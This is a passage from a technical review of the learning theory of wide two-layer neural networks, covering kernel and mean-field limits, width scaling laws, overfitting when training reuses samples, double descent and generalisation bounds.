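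The theorem of Jacot and colleagues applies only to gradient descent in infinitely small steps, on a fixed training set and for a fixed training time. It requires an activation function with a bounded second derivative, which excludes ReLU, although they thought the result would hold without this condition. It also gives no rate of convergence in K, so it can't be used to work out how wide a network has to be.

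A guarantee on training error is also weak evidence about test error. On the XOR mixture, kernel methods stay at chance unless the number of samples grows as D², and a network that follows the kernel limit has the same limitation. Lazy training also changes the width a network needs. A student that could copy its teacher with M units cannot do so if its first-layer weights stay at their initial values. It has to approximate the target with fixed random features, and may need far more than M of them.

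Chizat and colleagues showed that laziness comes from the scale of a model's output rather than from width itself. If a smooth model starts with zero output, multiplying the output by a large enough number makes it lazy at any width. The distance the weights move is then inversely proportional to that number, and so is the gap between the model's outputs and those of the linearised model over a fixed training time. They also proved that when a model has too few weights to fit every example, lazy training ends at a local minimum of the error, which is generally not the lowest error the model can reach.

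Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019) trained a two-layer ReLU network to learn from a teacher with three hidden units and 100 inputs. Test error rose as they increased the size of the initial weights, then levelled off at the error of the linearised model. They also made standard convolutional image classifiers lazy, meaning that the networks stayed close to their linearised models during training, and performance fell until it was no better than that of some classical linear methods. They concluded that laziness is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult high-dimensional tasks.

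### The mean-field limit

With α = 1/K, the output is the average of the units' individual outputs, so it depends only on how the units are distributed over possible weights. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied how SGD changes this distribution. Let θ stand for all the weights of one unit and h(x; θ) for that unit's output. The expected squared error is

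E[y²] + (2/K) Σₖ V(θₖ) + (1/K²) Σₖⱼ U(θₖ, θⱼ),

where V(θ) = −E[y h(x; θ)] and U(θ, θ′) = E[h(x; θ) h(x; θ′)]. The V term is low when a unit's output matches the labels, and the U term is high when two units do the same thing. Each unit therefore moves as if it were a particle on a surface of height

Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(θ′) dθ′,

where ρ is the distribution of all the units. For infinitely many units and small steps, the distribution obeys

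∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ),

apart from a constant factor in the time scale. The width K does not appear in this equation. Two networks that are both wide enough to follow it learn at the same speed and reach the same test error.

Mei and colleagues also bounded how far a finite network can stray. Up to training time T, its error differs from the infinite-width prediction by at most

C e^(CT) √(max(1/K, ε)) [√(D + log(K/ε)) + z],

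with probability at least 1 − e^(−z²). Here ε is the step size and C is a constant that does not depend on K or D. When K is much larger than D, ε is much smaller than 1/D and the time is short, this is small. Mei and colleagues drew the conclusion that extra units do no harm in this regime: if the distribution gets close to an optimum in a time that does not depend on D, then SGD needs a number of samples proportional to D, whatever the width.

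One theorem covers the task of telling apart two Gaussian clusters that have the same centre but different spreads. It shows that SGD gets within any chosen margin of the lowest possible error once the number of hidden units, K, exceeds a constant times the input dimension, D. Most other tasks have no comparable theorem.

The lowest error that K units can reach also approaches its infinite-width value quickly as K grows. The average output of K units drawn at random from the best distribution has variance proportional to 1/K, so the expected squared error exceeds the optimum by only about 1/K. *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks* (Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, 2018) extended this scaling to trained networks. Under the paper's conditions, the units approach the global minimum at a rate that does not depend on K, leaving an approximation error of order 1/K. The same scaling appeared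 in networks that learned an energy function from physics with up to 25 input dimensions.

### Whether wide networks always succeed

The squared error is a convex function of the distribution ρ, because the output is linear in ρ. This convexity doesn't guarantee that SGD avoids bad local minima, because SGD moves each unit's weights continuously. A unit can't jump from one region of weights to another, even if the jump would lower the error.

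Mei and colleagues constructed a failure of this kind. They again used the task with two Gaussian clusters, 320 inputs and 800 hidden units, but gave the units an activation function that first falls and then rises. They ran SGD from two sets of random weights that differed only in scale. One run ended with a low error and the other with a high one. The infinite-width equation predicted both outcomes, so adding more units would not have prevented the high error.

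Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, identified conditions that rule out such failures. The initial units must be spread over all directions, and each unit's contribution must scale in a simple way with its weights. ReLU units satisfy the second condition, as do sigmoidal units with trainable output weights. Under these conditions, if the distribution converges, it converges to a global minimum. While the error is above the minimum, Ψ is negative in some direction, and a unit that already points roughly that way grows, which lowers the error.

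On the XOR mixture, the initial spread of units matters because runs fail when one of the four groups starts without a unit. This cannot happen with infinitely many units.

Three limits of this theorem matter in practice: it assumes that the distribution converges, gives no rate, and doesn't specify a sufficient width. It also describes training with exact gradients in continuous time. It applies to ReLU networks only after a change in how the weights enter the network, because the kink in the ReLU makes the gradient discontinuous.

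The width needed to cover every direction with random units grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With two inputs, a third of all random vectors lie within 60 degrees of any given direction, but with 100 inputs only about one in 20 million does. Chizat and Bach's simulations suggest that networks don't need this coverage. In several artificial problems, their networks needed only slightly more units than a teacher network had in order to recover the teacher's units. In an example with two inputs and a ReLU teacher of four units, a student with five units failed, while students with 10 and 100 units succeeded.

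Mei and colleagues obtained a more general guarantee by changing the algorithm to add random noise to every weight at each step and to penalize large weights. The infinite-width equation then has a single resting point, which training reaches from almost any start. But their proof requires a width that grows as e^(CT), and it suggests that the training time T can grow exponentially with the dimension D, so the required width could be doubly exponential in D. The guarantee covers nearly every task, but it doesn't help in choosing the width of an actual network.

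### Which quantity goes to infinity first

The two theories appear to conflict on the effect of width. In Goldt and colleagues' theory, which takes the input dimension D to infinity with the number of hidden units K fixed, a noisy student's final error depends on K. In the mean-field theory, which takes K to infinity with D fixed, K has no effect.

Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs*, derived both from one set of equations. They used Gaussian inputs, a two-layer teacher and a student that averages its units. Measured in units of time in which one step lasts η/(KD), the overlaps between student and teacher units obey

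dR/dt = learning term,

and the overlaps among student units obey

dQ/dt = learning term + (η/K) × noise term.

The noise term comes from estimating each gradient with a single sample. Up to time t, the actual overlaps differ from the solution of these equations by at most e^(Ct) √(η/(KD)), if the activation function and its first two derivatives are bounded and η/K does not grow. There are three ways to make that difference small, and they have different consequences:

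- If η goes to zero while K and D stay fixed, the noise term vanishes. The student follows the gradient of the exact expected error and can still get stuck in a local minimum.
- If D goes to infinity while K and η stay fixed, the noise term remains. Noisy labels leave a positive final error, and narrow students can still fail.
- If K goes to infinity while D and η stay fixed, the noise term vanishes and the distribution of units obeys the mean-field equation.

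The factor η/K explains the apparent disagreement about width. When a student averages its K units, widening it at a fixed learning rate η shrinks the error due to label noise until it is negligible, and K then has no visible effect. Goldt and colleagues' students with output weights fixed at 1 don't average their units, so the mean-field limit doesn't cover their rising error.

Arnaboldi and colleagues also made the equations usable for wide students. A student with 1,000 units and a teacher with five have more than a million overlaps. But only the teacher's five directions matter for the task, and the rest of each student vector behaves much like a random direction, so it is enough to track five overlaps and one length per unit, or 6,000 numbers in all. Over a fixed time, this approximation adds an error of order 1/√K, up to a logarithmic factor, and treating the random directions as exactly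 perpendicular adds another of order 1/√D. The bound of Mei and colleagues applies to more general data, but it is of order √(D/K) and so requires many more units than inputs.

When K and D grow together, the ratio η/K still determines the outcome. The axes of Veiga and colleagues' phase diagram are the exponents of the width and the learning rate, and the table gives a few points on it. The fourth column is the number of SGD steps, and therefore samples, needed to change the overlaps by an amount of order 1.

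| Width K | Learning rate η | Ratio η/K | Steps needed | Result with noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | fixed | constant | order D | error settles at a level set by the noise |
| grows as D | fixed | shrinks as 1/D | order D² | error tends to zero |
| grows as D | grows as D | constant | order D | error settles at a level set by the noise |
| fixed | grows as D^(1/4) | grows as D^(1/4) | order √D | noise dominates and the student learns nothing |
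| fixed | grows as D | grows as D | – | the theory does not apply |

The theory stops applying when η/K grows faster than √D. A single step then changes the overlaps by an amount of order 1, so randomness cannot average out over many small steps. Veiga and colleagues recommended staying in the region where the error tends to zero, but close to its boundary, because moving further in requires more samples.

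The boundaries blur at moderate sizes. In simulations with D = 100, students in the region where noise should dominate still learned, and their final error was similar to that of students on the boundary. With a fixed width and η proportional to D^(−1/4), the final error should also fall as D^(−1/4). The fitted exponents at three noise levels were −0.20, −0.30 and −0.20.

All these theorems hold training time fixed while other quantities go to infinity. This is a serious restriction because a random student starts with overlaps of order 1/√D with its teacher. If D goes to infinity first, these overlaps become exactly zero, and the student never specialises in the limiting equations. A real student does leave this unspecialised state, but even on simple tasks the time it needs grows as log D. With t = c log D, the factor e^(Ct) becomes a power of D, which can outweigh the 1/√D meant to keep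 the error small. The mean-field description can break down at long times for the same reason.

### Teachers that no small network can match

So far, the teacher has had a small number of units, M, and any student units beyond M have counted as surplus. Real tasks may have no such number. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies teachers with many units of decreasing importance. The units have perpendicular weight vectors, and unit m has an output weight proportional to m^(−β). The labels are noiseless, and the activation function gives online SGD a long initial plateau. Each student unit's output weight equals the squared length of its weight vector, so a single update trains both layers, and all the student units start very small.

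The student learns the teacher's units one at a time, roughly in order of importance. A student unit's overlap with teacher unit m grows very slowly at first, then rises sharply at a time proportional to m^β. The student unit then quickly grows to the right length, which removes the teacher unit's contribution from the error. Training no longer pulls the other student units in that direction, so they can still align with other teacher units. Student units that haven't aligned with any teacher unit stay close to zero, so the network's effective width is smaller than K.

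Each discovery lowers the squared error by an amount proportional to m^(−2β). If β is greater than ½, the error left after the first m discoveries is proportional to

m^(−2β) summed over all later units ≈ m^(1−2β)/(2β − 1).

Ren and colleagues proved that a student with K units learns about K teacher units, apart from a logarithmic factor. The error after training time t is therefore of order

K^(1−2β) + t^((1−2β)/β),

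where the first term is due to limited width and the second to limited training. The many sudden drops merge into a smooth power law.

As a simplified example, if β = 0.8 and a student with K units learns exactly the K most important units of an infinitely wide teacher, then 10 units leave 18% of the original error, 100 leave 4.6% and 1,000 leave 1.2%. No finite width eliminates the error, but each tenfold increase in width cuts it to about a quarter.

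Extra width helps only if training lasts long enough to use it. By time t, the student has found about t^(1/β) teacher units, so a much wider student has many idle units, though these can become necessary later in training. If computation is proportional to the width K times t, the best width for an amount of computation B grows as B^(1/(1+β)), and the error then falls as B^((1−2β)/(1+β)). For β = 0.8, the best width grows as B^0.56 and the error falls as B^(−1/3). Doubling the width then requires 1.7 times as much training time and about 3.5 times as much computation, and it lowers the error by about a third.

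Ren and colleagues tested the prediction with 2,048 inputs, a teacher with 1,024 units and students of various widths. As computation increased, the error fell slightly faster than predicted, because the teacher had a finite number of units. These simulations used gradient descent on the exact expected error, so they did not test the effect of sampling noise. The teacher was also much wider than the theorem allows, since the proof requires M to be at most a small power of D. If β is below ½, the less important units together contribute so much that the student needs about as many units as the teacher to reach a small error.

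Whether it makes sense to count surplus units can also depend on the amount of data. In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) calculated the lowest error any method could achieve when K is proportional to D and the number of samples n is proportional to D². Their student has the same width as the teacher and is given the distribution of the teacher's weights. The calculation uses methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, but simulations with 150 inputs agree well with it.

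They found that the best student changes suddenly when the number of samples passes a threshold. Below the threshold, it can recover only certain combinations of the teacher's weights, chiefly the vector Σ vₘ wₘ and the D × D matrix Σ vₘ wₘ wₘᵀ. Many different sets of hidden units produce the same vector and matrix, so no student unit corresponds to a particular teacher unit, and the student's units can't be divided into matched and surplus ones. Above the threshold, the best student's units line up with individual teacher units, and its error falls much faster as the data increase.

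With modest label noise, the threshold for a network with Gaussian first-layer weights and half as many ReLU units as inputs is about 5.5D² samples, where D is the number of inputs. A network with 150 inputs would have 75 hidden units and 11,250 first-layer weights, and its threshold would be about 125,000 samples, or about 11 per first-layer weight.

Training may not find the better solution even with enough samples. In simulations of this ReLU example, a sampling method found it only when started near the teacher's weights. In other cases, the same method and Adam, a widely used variant of SGD, could approach it from random weights, but the time they needed seemed to grow exponentially with D. For some distributions of the output weights, the evidence was inconclusive. Surplus units might make the search easier, as they do for small teachers, but these experiments didn't test that because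 the student and teacher always had the same width.

### How closely finite networks follow the limits

Finite networks often follow the infinite-width equations much more closely than the theorems guarantee. Mei and colleagues trained a network with 800 units and 40 inputs, and the distribution of its weights closely matched the solution of the mean-field equation throughout training. Their error bound for this network is 0.27 multiplied by a constant and by an exponential in time. Arnaboldi and colleagues' equations agreed well with simulated students with only ten units when the learning rate was small. Jacot and colleagues reported that wide networks trained on MNIST digits and on points on a circle behaved much as the kernel limit predicts.

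These comparisons test the theories under favourable conditions, since each network used the output factor and step size that the theory calls for. The theories are useful in practice partly because they also predict that a learning rate tuned on a narrow network should suit a wide one after a simple conversion. Engineers apply this idea to deep networks under the name "maximal update parametrisation", which saves them from tuning large models directly.

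The learning rate η should be proportional to 1/(α²K), where K is the width and α is the scaling factor in the network's formula. In the kernel limit, α is 1/√K, so the learning rate can stay the same at every width. Jacot and colleagues used a rate of 1.0 and noted that this resembles a rate of 0.01 in an ordinary network of width 100, which has no scaling factor. By the same rule, an ordinary network of width 1,000 would need a rate of about 0.001.

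In the mean-field limit, η/K should stay constant as K grows. Mei and colleagues built this into their algorithm by leaving the factor 1/K out of the gradient, and their step size has an upper limit that depends on D but not on K. The results of Richert and colleagues and of Bocchi and colleagues also fit this rule. However, keeping η/K constant cancels the reduction in final error that extra width would otherwise bring.

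How narrow the network used for tuning can be depends on the task. For the noiseless squared target in *Escaping mediocrity*, tuning η/K on a single unit gives a sixth of the right value for a very wide network. Tuning on four units gives a value a third too small, and tuning on 20 units gives one about 6% too small.

For wide teachers, the conversion may fail for a different reason. The theorem of Ren and colleagues requires a learning rate small enough for the least important teacher unit the student is meant to find. A wider student with enough training time can find less important units, so the permitted learning rate falls as the student gets wider. If the number of samples is fixed in advance, the rate can be higher because it only has to suit the units the student has time to find. The condition is sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so it doesn't prove that a rate tuned on a narrow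 student would fail on a wide one.

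## Training repeatedly on the same data

When a network trains repeatedly on n fixed samples, the label noise is the same on every pass, so its effects add up, and a wide network may eventually fit the noise. The online equations then no longer apply, and their predictions about width can fail, as they did when Goldt and colleagues reused a small training set. The important questions become how much noise a network of a given width can fit and how long that takes.

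### The size of the output weights

In 1996 Peter Bartlett proved that a network's capacity to fit noise depends more on the size of its output weights than on their number. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, state the result for the network

φ(x) = (1/K) Σₖ vₖ g(wₖ·x),

in which every first-layer vector wₖ has length 1. Let a be the average absolute value of the output weights vₖ. To measure the network's capacity, draw n standard Gaussian numbers zᵢ, adjust the weights until the average of zᵢφ(xᵢ) over the training inputs is as large as possible, and average that maximum over many draws. The result, called the Gaussian complexity, is at most

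L a √(D/n),

where L depends only on the activation function.

The width K is absent because the network's output is an average over its units. The average of zᵢφ(xᵢ) therefore can't exceed the best single unit's value multiplied by a. One unit has only D weights, so it can match n random numbers only to a degree of about √(D/n), and adding units doesn't raise that limit.

*A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) applies the same step layer by layer and gets a bound for deeper networks that also does not depend on width. A factor of √K appears in bounds for networks with a limited sum of squared output weights, because the absolute values of K equal weights add up to √K times the absolute value of a single weight with the same sum of squares. *The Efficacy of L₁ Regularization in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2020) has a bound that does not depend on K and is proportional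 to V√(D log n / n), where the constant V defines the class of networks.

The bound also gives a minimum size for the output weights of a network that fits pure noise. If the labels are yᵢ = σzᵢ and the network fits them all, the average of zᵢφ(xᵢ) is the average of σzᵢ², which is about σ. The complexity must then be at least σ, so

a ≥ (σ/L) √(n/D) = (σ/L) √(n/(KD)) √K.

If n/(KD), the number of samples per first-layer weight, stays fixed as the network widens, the average output weight has to be of order √K for the network to fit the noise. For example, with n/(KD) = 0.3, σ = 0.3 and L = 1, the average must be at least 1.6 for 100 hidden units and 16 for 10,000. A network whose output weights start near 1 therefore has to increase them during training, and a wider network has to increase them further.

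### A theory of training on reused samples

Montanari and Urbani worked out how long this growth takes. Each input x consists of D independent standard Gaussian numbers, and its label is a function of one weighted sum of them, u·x, plus noise of variance σ². The network has to learn the direction u. Both layers train by gradient flow, which is gradient descent on the whole training set with infinitely small steps, and the first-layer weight vectors keep length 1. All output weights start at the same value, a₀. They scale time so that each weight moves at a speed proportional to n/(KD), the number of samples per first-layer weight, so the speed does not depend on K when this ratio is fixed. In most of their examples the ratio is 0.3, which gives the network about 3.3 first-layer weights per sample at every width.

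The error on one training example is a random function of the network's weights, because the input and the noise are random. Montanari and Urbani replace it with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance, which keeps the average product of any two units' outputs but discards other details of the outputs' distribution. They then derive equations for the limit of large n and D using dynamical mean-field theory, a technique from the physics of disordered materials that is different from the mean-field limit of wide networks. Mathematicians have proved equations of this kind without the Gaussian step, but those equations are harder to analyse for large K.

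When training reuses the same examples, the current overlaps between weight vectors are not enough to predict the next step, because the weights already depend on those examples. The equations must therefore track how each weight vector overlaps with its own earlier values and how a small perturbation at one time affects the weights later. If the output weights start equal, all the units behave alike on average, so the equations need to describe only one typical unit and one typical pair of units. Montanari and Urbani solved these equations numerically for increasing K and derived the limit of large K at fixed n/(KD).

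### Starting from small output weights

If a₀ does not grow with K, training goes through three stages:

| Time | Average output weight | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| order 1 | order 1 | falls | falls with the training error |
| between 1 and K | grows, but stays far below √K | falls slowly | changes little |
| order K and later | reaches order √K | falls to zero | rises |

In one of their examples, the noise has σ = 0.3 and the target has the same shape as the activation function. The average product of two units' outputs is 0.9z + z³/6, where z is the overlap of their weight vectors, so a unit's output has variance 0.9 from its linear part and 0.167 from its cubic part. Test error here is half the average squared error on new noisy labels, so even a perfect network has an error of σ²/2 = 0.045. A network that always outputs zero has an error of 0.578. In the limit of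 large K, the first stage lowers the error to 0.045. By the end of the third stage, it has risen to at least 0.128.

The test error rises because the network loses most of what it has learned about u. Let b be the overlap of a typical first-layer vector with u. In the third stage, a grows to order √K and b shrinks to order 1/√K, while the product ab stays close to 1. The linear part of the network's output along u is proportional to ab, so it remains correct. The cubic part is proportional to ab³, which is about 1/a² and shrinks toward zero as a grows. Losing the cubic part adds 0.083 to the error, raising it from 0.045 to 0.128, and the fitted noise adds a further term proportional to a²/K. Montanari and Urbani call this loss "feature unlearning". The final test error is the same as that of a kernel method.

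The speed of the third stage depends on the output weights, which change slowly while the first-layer weights quickly adjust to them. The training error at any moment is therefore close to what it would be if the output weights had been at their current size throughout. The output weights stop growing at about the smallest size at which gradient flow can fit every label. Training thus favours small output weights without an explicit penalty, much as Neyshabur and colleagues hypothesised, but the final network is still worse than the one reached earlier in training.

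Labels that are pure noise lead to the same slow growth, although the network has nothing to learn from them. At times of order 1, the network's output shrinks towards zero. By times of order √K, the first-layer vectors have changed direction, but the training error has barely changed. The training error falls only at times of order K, when the output weights approach √K.

### Starting from large output weights

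A network whose output weights start at a fixed multiple of √K can fit noise much sooner. In a time of order 1/K, its first-layer vectors move by only about 1/√K, and the network learns the best linear approximation to the target. At times of order 1, the vectors turn substantially, but at right angles to u. The training error then falls without changing the test error, because the network is fitting noise.

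In the limit of large K, this network never learns the nonlinear part of the target and fits it as if it were more noise. In the cubic example, the nonlinear part adds 0.167 to the real noise variance of 0.09, for a total of 0.257, almost three times the variance of the real noise alone. If the initial output weights are too small to fit this combined noise, they grow to the required size in a third stage, at times of order K, and the test error rises.

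Montanari and Urbani also calculated how the final test error depends on K when the initial output weights are large enough for the network to fit every label without increasing them. They fixed n/(KD) at 0.3 and σ at 0.6. If the activation function has a quadratic part, the error approaches its infinite-width value from below, so some networks of moderate width do better than much wider ones. A finite network's vectors have an overlap b of order 1/√K with u, and its output weights are of order √K. The quadratic part of its output, proportional to ab², is therefore of order 1/√K, which is large enough for the network to learn some of the target's quadratic part. The advantage over infinite width shrinks at about the same rate. If the activation function has no quadratic part, the error usually falls steadily as K grows, and its difference from the infinite-width value shrinks roughly as 1/K.

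In the first of these patterns, extra width raises the test error even though the wider networks also train on more samples. Montanari and Urbani note that a similar pattern had appeared, unexplained, in earlier experiments with real networks.

### How well the theory describes SGD

Montanari and Urbani tested the theory by training two-layer networks with SGD, using finite, noisy steps instead of gradient flow and real activation functions instead of Gaussian substitutes. On pure noise with σ = 0.6, the output weights and the training error closely followed the predicted curves. The output weights stayed near their starting value for a period that lengthened with K, and the training error began to drop rapidly at about the time the weights started to grow. The runs for different widths fell roughly onto one curve when plotted as a/√K against t/K.

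They made a similar comparison with a learnable target, 200 inputs and σ = 0.3, this time including the test error, and concluded that the theory describes real networks well. All of these experiments used the Gaussian inputs that the theory assumes, so they do not show how long overfitting would be delayed on photographs. With a learnable target, the numerical solutions indicate that the overfitting stage begins at a time proportional to K, but they covered too few widths to determine how long it lasts.

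### The proved part of the delay

Montanari and Urbani proved a weaker form of the delay without the Gaussian substitution, for gradient flow and bounded activation functions whose slope is also bounded. An output weight changes at a speed that is at most proportional to the square root of the training error. Gradient flow never increases the training error, so its initial value limits the speed throughout training. Every output weight therefore stays below a₀ + a₁t, where a₁ doesn't depend on K if n/(KD) is fixed. Putting this limit into a bound of Bartlett's type gives

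test error − training error ≤ C (a₀ + a₁t)² / √K,

with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The constant C depends on the noise, the activation function and n/(KD).

Multiplying the width by 16 multiplies √K by four, so a₀ + a₁t can double without weakening the guarantee. Once a₁t is much larger than a₀, the guaranteed safe time doubles, while the non-rigorous theory predicts a 16-fold increase. The guarantee covers times well below K^(1/4), and the theory predicts safety up to times of order K. For 10,000 hidden units, these limits are 10 and 10,000, ignoring constants.

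Part of the difference comes from how fast the output weights can grow. The proof allows them to grow in proportion to t, but on pure noise the theory predicts that they grow only as t/√K between times √K and K. A second theorem shows that the network also follows the mean-field equations for wide networks while it reuses its samples, but only up to a time of order (log K)^(1/3), which increases by just 26% when the network goes from 100 to 10,000 units.

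### More units with more data, or with the same data

All these comparisons hold n/(KD) fixed, so a wider network also gets more training samples. With 200 inputs and a ratio of 0.3, a network with 100 hidden units trains on 6,000 samples, and one with 1,000 hidden units trains on 60,000. Montanari and Urbani's conclusion that overfitting starts later in larger networks therefore applies to networks whose training sets grow with them, which is a different case from choosing a width for a fixed set of 6,000 samples.

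The proof relies heavily on the additional samples. The factor 1/√K comes from √(D/n), which is proportional to 1/√K only because n grows in proportion to K. If n and D stay fixed, √(D/n) does not shrink as the network widens. A wider network also no longer needs a larger output weight to fit noise, because the minimum required, (σ/L)√(n/D), does not increase.

An appendix to the paper examines fixed n/D in one simple case, where the labels are pure noise of variance 1 and the output weights are fixed at 1. With the activation function used in that case, training can fit every label only if n/D is below a threshold, which tends to about 1.18 as K grows. Even a very wide network with 200 inputs can therefore fit only about 236 random labels. The threshold depends on the ratio of the output weights to σ, so larger output weights or weaker noise would raise it.

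Below the threshold, the time needed to fit the noise is proportional to K. Unlike the earlier delay, this one arises because the weights move more slowly in a wider network. Each weight's speed is proportional to n/(KD), so it falls as K grows when n/D is fixed. Learning a real target would also take a time proportional to K, because the equations for the learning stage contain the same factor. The appendix does not include a learnable target, but its result suggests that adding units without adding data does not delay overfitting relative to learning. Consistent with this, the published abstract of Montanari and Urbani gives two conditions for the separation between learning and overfitting, a large width and a large number of samples per input dimension.

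### Stopping early and training on

The simplest way to avoid fitting noise is early stopping, or ending training when the error on held-out data begins to rise. In Montanari and Urbani's theory, the best time to stop is at the end of the first stage. If the network started with small output weights, training can continue long after that with little increase in test error, and this period is longer for wider networks if the training set grows with the width. Large initial output weights remove much of the benefit of early stopping, because the network has learned only the linear part of the target by the time it starts to fit noise.

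Older simulations also support early stopping in wide networks. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) reports that the test error of early-stopped student networks kept falling as their width increased well beyond both the number of training samples and the width of the teacher network. The largest networks also overtrained less than those of intermediate size. The paper's explanation again involves the output weights, whose size can limit a network's complexity however many hidden units it has.

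Early stopping can also end training too soon. In some experiments, the test error stays high long after the network has fitted its training data and then drops, often abruptly, which researchers call grokking. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) derives conditions for this late improvement in a broad family of networks trained with weight decay. It splits the test error into three parts, due to the training data, imperfect fitting, and oscillations of the learned function between the training points. The late improvement occurs when the fitting error becomes small before the oscillations die down. Training must then stay close to a perfect fit long enough to smooth them out.

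Wang and colleagues train with weight decay and Montanari and Urbani do not, which may explain the opposite outcomes. Without weight decay, nothing counteracts the growth in output weights caused by noise. Wang and colleagues' conditions set a minimum width, requiring at least one layer to have more weights than the number of samples times the number of outputs, but they do not imply that wider networks improve sooner.

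### Double descent

If a network trains until it fits every label, its test error may show double descent as width increases. In double descent, the test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak at about the size where the model can just fit all the training labels, and then falls again. The classical U-shaped curve is the part before the second fall.

Linear regression on P independent Gaussian features shows where the peak comes from. When several sets of weights fit the labels, suppose the regression picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent from zero does. The label noise then adds the following amounts to the expected squared error:

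σ² P / (n − P − 1) if P < n − 1

σ² n / (P − n − 1) if P > n + 1

With 100 samples, label noise adds 1.0σ² to the test error for 50 features, 10σ² for 90, 11σ² for 110, 1.0σ² for 200 and 0.11σ² for 1,000. When the number of features P equals the number of samples n, only one set of weights fits the noisy labels exactly, and those weights are usually very large. Adding more features allows many other exact fits, some with much smaller weights, so the size of the weights again matters rather than their number.

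The P features of a random features model are not independent, because they all depend on the same D inputs, so the effect of noise need not fall to zero as P grows, but extra features can still help. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) studies models that fit both the values of a noisy function and k of its slopes at each of n samples, with almost no penalty on large weights. These models can fit all the training data once P reaches (k + 1)n, instead of n. When the noise is not too strong, the lowest test error occurs with more features than this. The benefit does not extend to every measure of error. If the test error also includes errors in the slopes, models trained only on values get worse at every size as the noise increases.

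The peak may be harder to see when both layers of a two-layer network are trained. Neyshabur and colleagues found no peak, even when some labels were wrong. This may be because a training run of ordinary length near the threshold stops before fitting all the noise, which would lower the peak. In Montanari and Urbani's appendix, the time needed to fit pure noise grows as the inverse square of the distance from the threshold, so a network ten times closer to it needs about 100 times as long.

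### When fitting noisy labels does harm

Researchers distinguish three outcomes for a model that fits every noisy label as the training set grows. Overfitting is benign if the test error still approaches the best possible value. It is tempered if the test error settles at a somewhat higher level that typically depends on the amount of noise. It is catastrophic if the model does no better than guessing or its error grows without limit.

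*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) reports that almost all theoretical results establishing benign overfitting in neural networks need many more input dimensions than samples. The paper keeps the dimension fixed while the number of samples grows, which is often more realistic, and finds that fitting the noise is harmful. In very high dimensions, a spike in the learned function that fits one wrong label can occupy a region that new inputs almost never reach. With few dimensions, a typical new input has training points close to it on all sides, so such a spike affects a larger share of new inputs.

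Montanari and Urbani's networks fall between these extremes, so their overfitting is tempered. When the initial output weights are small and the width and the number of samples per dimension grow with n/(KD) fixed, the error after complete training stays above the best possible value. In the cubic example it is at least 0.128, above the best value of 0.045 but far below the 0.578 of a network that outputs zero. Much of the excess error comes from losing the nonlinear part of the target rather than from noise in the predictions.

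Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, reached a similar conclusion for a ReLU network drawn at random, without an optimiser, from all those that fit the training labels with weights of limited size. They counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from the true function by more than a small tolerance. If an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the labels, then, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the probability of a wrong prediction is at most about Kε, where K is the number of hidden units per layer. This bound is tempered in ε, but it weakens as the width grows. With 1% of the labels corrupted and 100 hidden units per layer, it already allows every prediction to be wrong. The result also requires the depth to grow with n, so it does not apply to two-layer networks.

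### Whether recent bounds depend on width

Madhow and Wang's bound for clean labels covers two-layer networks. Suppose a network of width K is trained on n examples with input dimension D. If M hidden units are enough to represent the target, the probability of a wrong prediction is at most of order KMD/n, up to logarithmic factors. For deep networks, this improves on bounds based on parameter count, because the number of weights grows as the square of the width while the bound grows only linearly. A two-layer network has only about KD weights, so for these networks the bound is no better than one based on parameter count.

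Nguwi and Privault (2026), in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, derived bounds that one can calculate before training a network with SGD. When both layers train at the same learning rate, the bound is

(1 + C₂) × 2/√n,

where C₂ is proportional to D + K and also depends on the learning rates and the number of steps. For networks much wider than their input, the bound therefore grows in proportion to K. With a constant learning rate and weak weight decay, it also grows exponentially with training time.

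This 1/√n rate assumes that the n samples used to measure the error are independent of the training samples. The bound therefore describes how accurately a fresh test set estimates the expected loss, not the gap between training loss and expected loss that opens when a network fits its training data. Without that assumption, Nguwi and Privault's rate for a network with one output is n^(−1/(D + 1)). With ten inputs (D = 10), halving the bound would take about 2,000 times as many samples.

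| Result | What it limits | Dependence on width K |
|---|---|---|
| Bartlett | capacity to fit noise, for a given average output weight | none |
| Montanari and Urbani | gap between test and training error up to time t, with n/(KD) fixed | shrinks as 1/√K, because n grows with K |
| Madhow and Wang, clean labels | probability of a wrong prediction by a randomly chosen fit | grows as K |
| Nguwi and Privault, both layers trained | error of an estimate from n fresh samples | grows as D + K |

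These bounds are all upper limits, so a bound that grows with K does not show that the error grows. In Nguwi and Privault's bound, the width enters through the initial weights. They give each output weight a variance of 2 in a network with one output, so the squares of the K output weights add up to about 2K before training begins. When the output weights are frozen, the bound contains the size of those weights but no separate factor for the number of units.

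## Whether the benefit comes from SGD or from the architecture

A wide network can fit its training set in many ways, and some fits generalise better than others. Neyshabur and colleagues asserted that most fits generalise terribly and suspected that the optimiser finds the good ones. If most fits were good, the choice of optimiser would hardly matter. Researchers can test whether most fits are good by finding fits without an optimiser.

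### Guessing weights until they fit

One can sample networks without SGD by drawing all the weights at random and keeping only the networks that classify every training example correctly. Their average test accuracy shows how well the architecture and the distribution of random weights do without SGD. If widening the network helps sampled and SGD-trained networks equally, the architecture explains the gain, but if it helps only the trained ones, the gain comes from which of the networks that fit the training data SGD tends to find.

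Sampling is feasible only for tiny training sets, because random guessing between two classes gets every label right about once in 65,536 attempts for 16 examples, and about once in 4.3 billion for 32.

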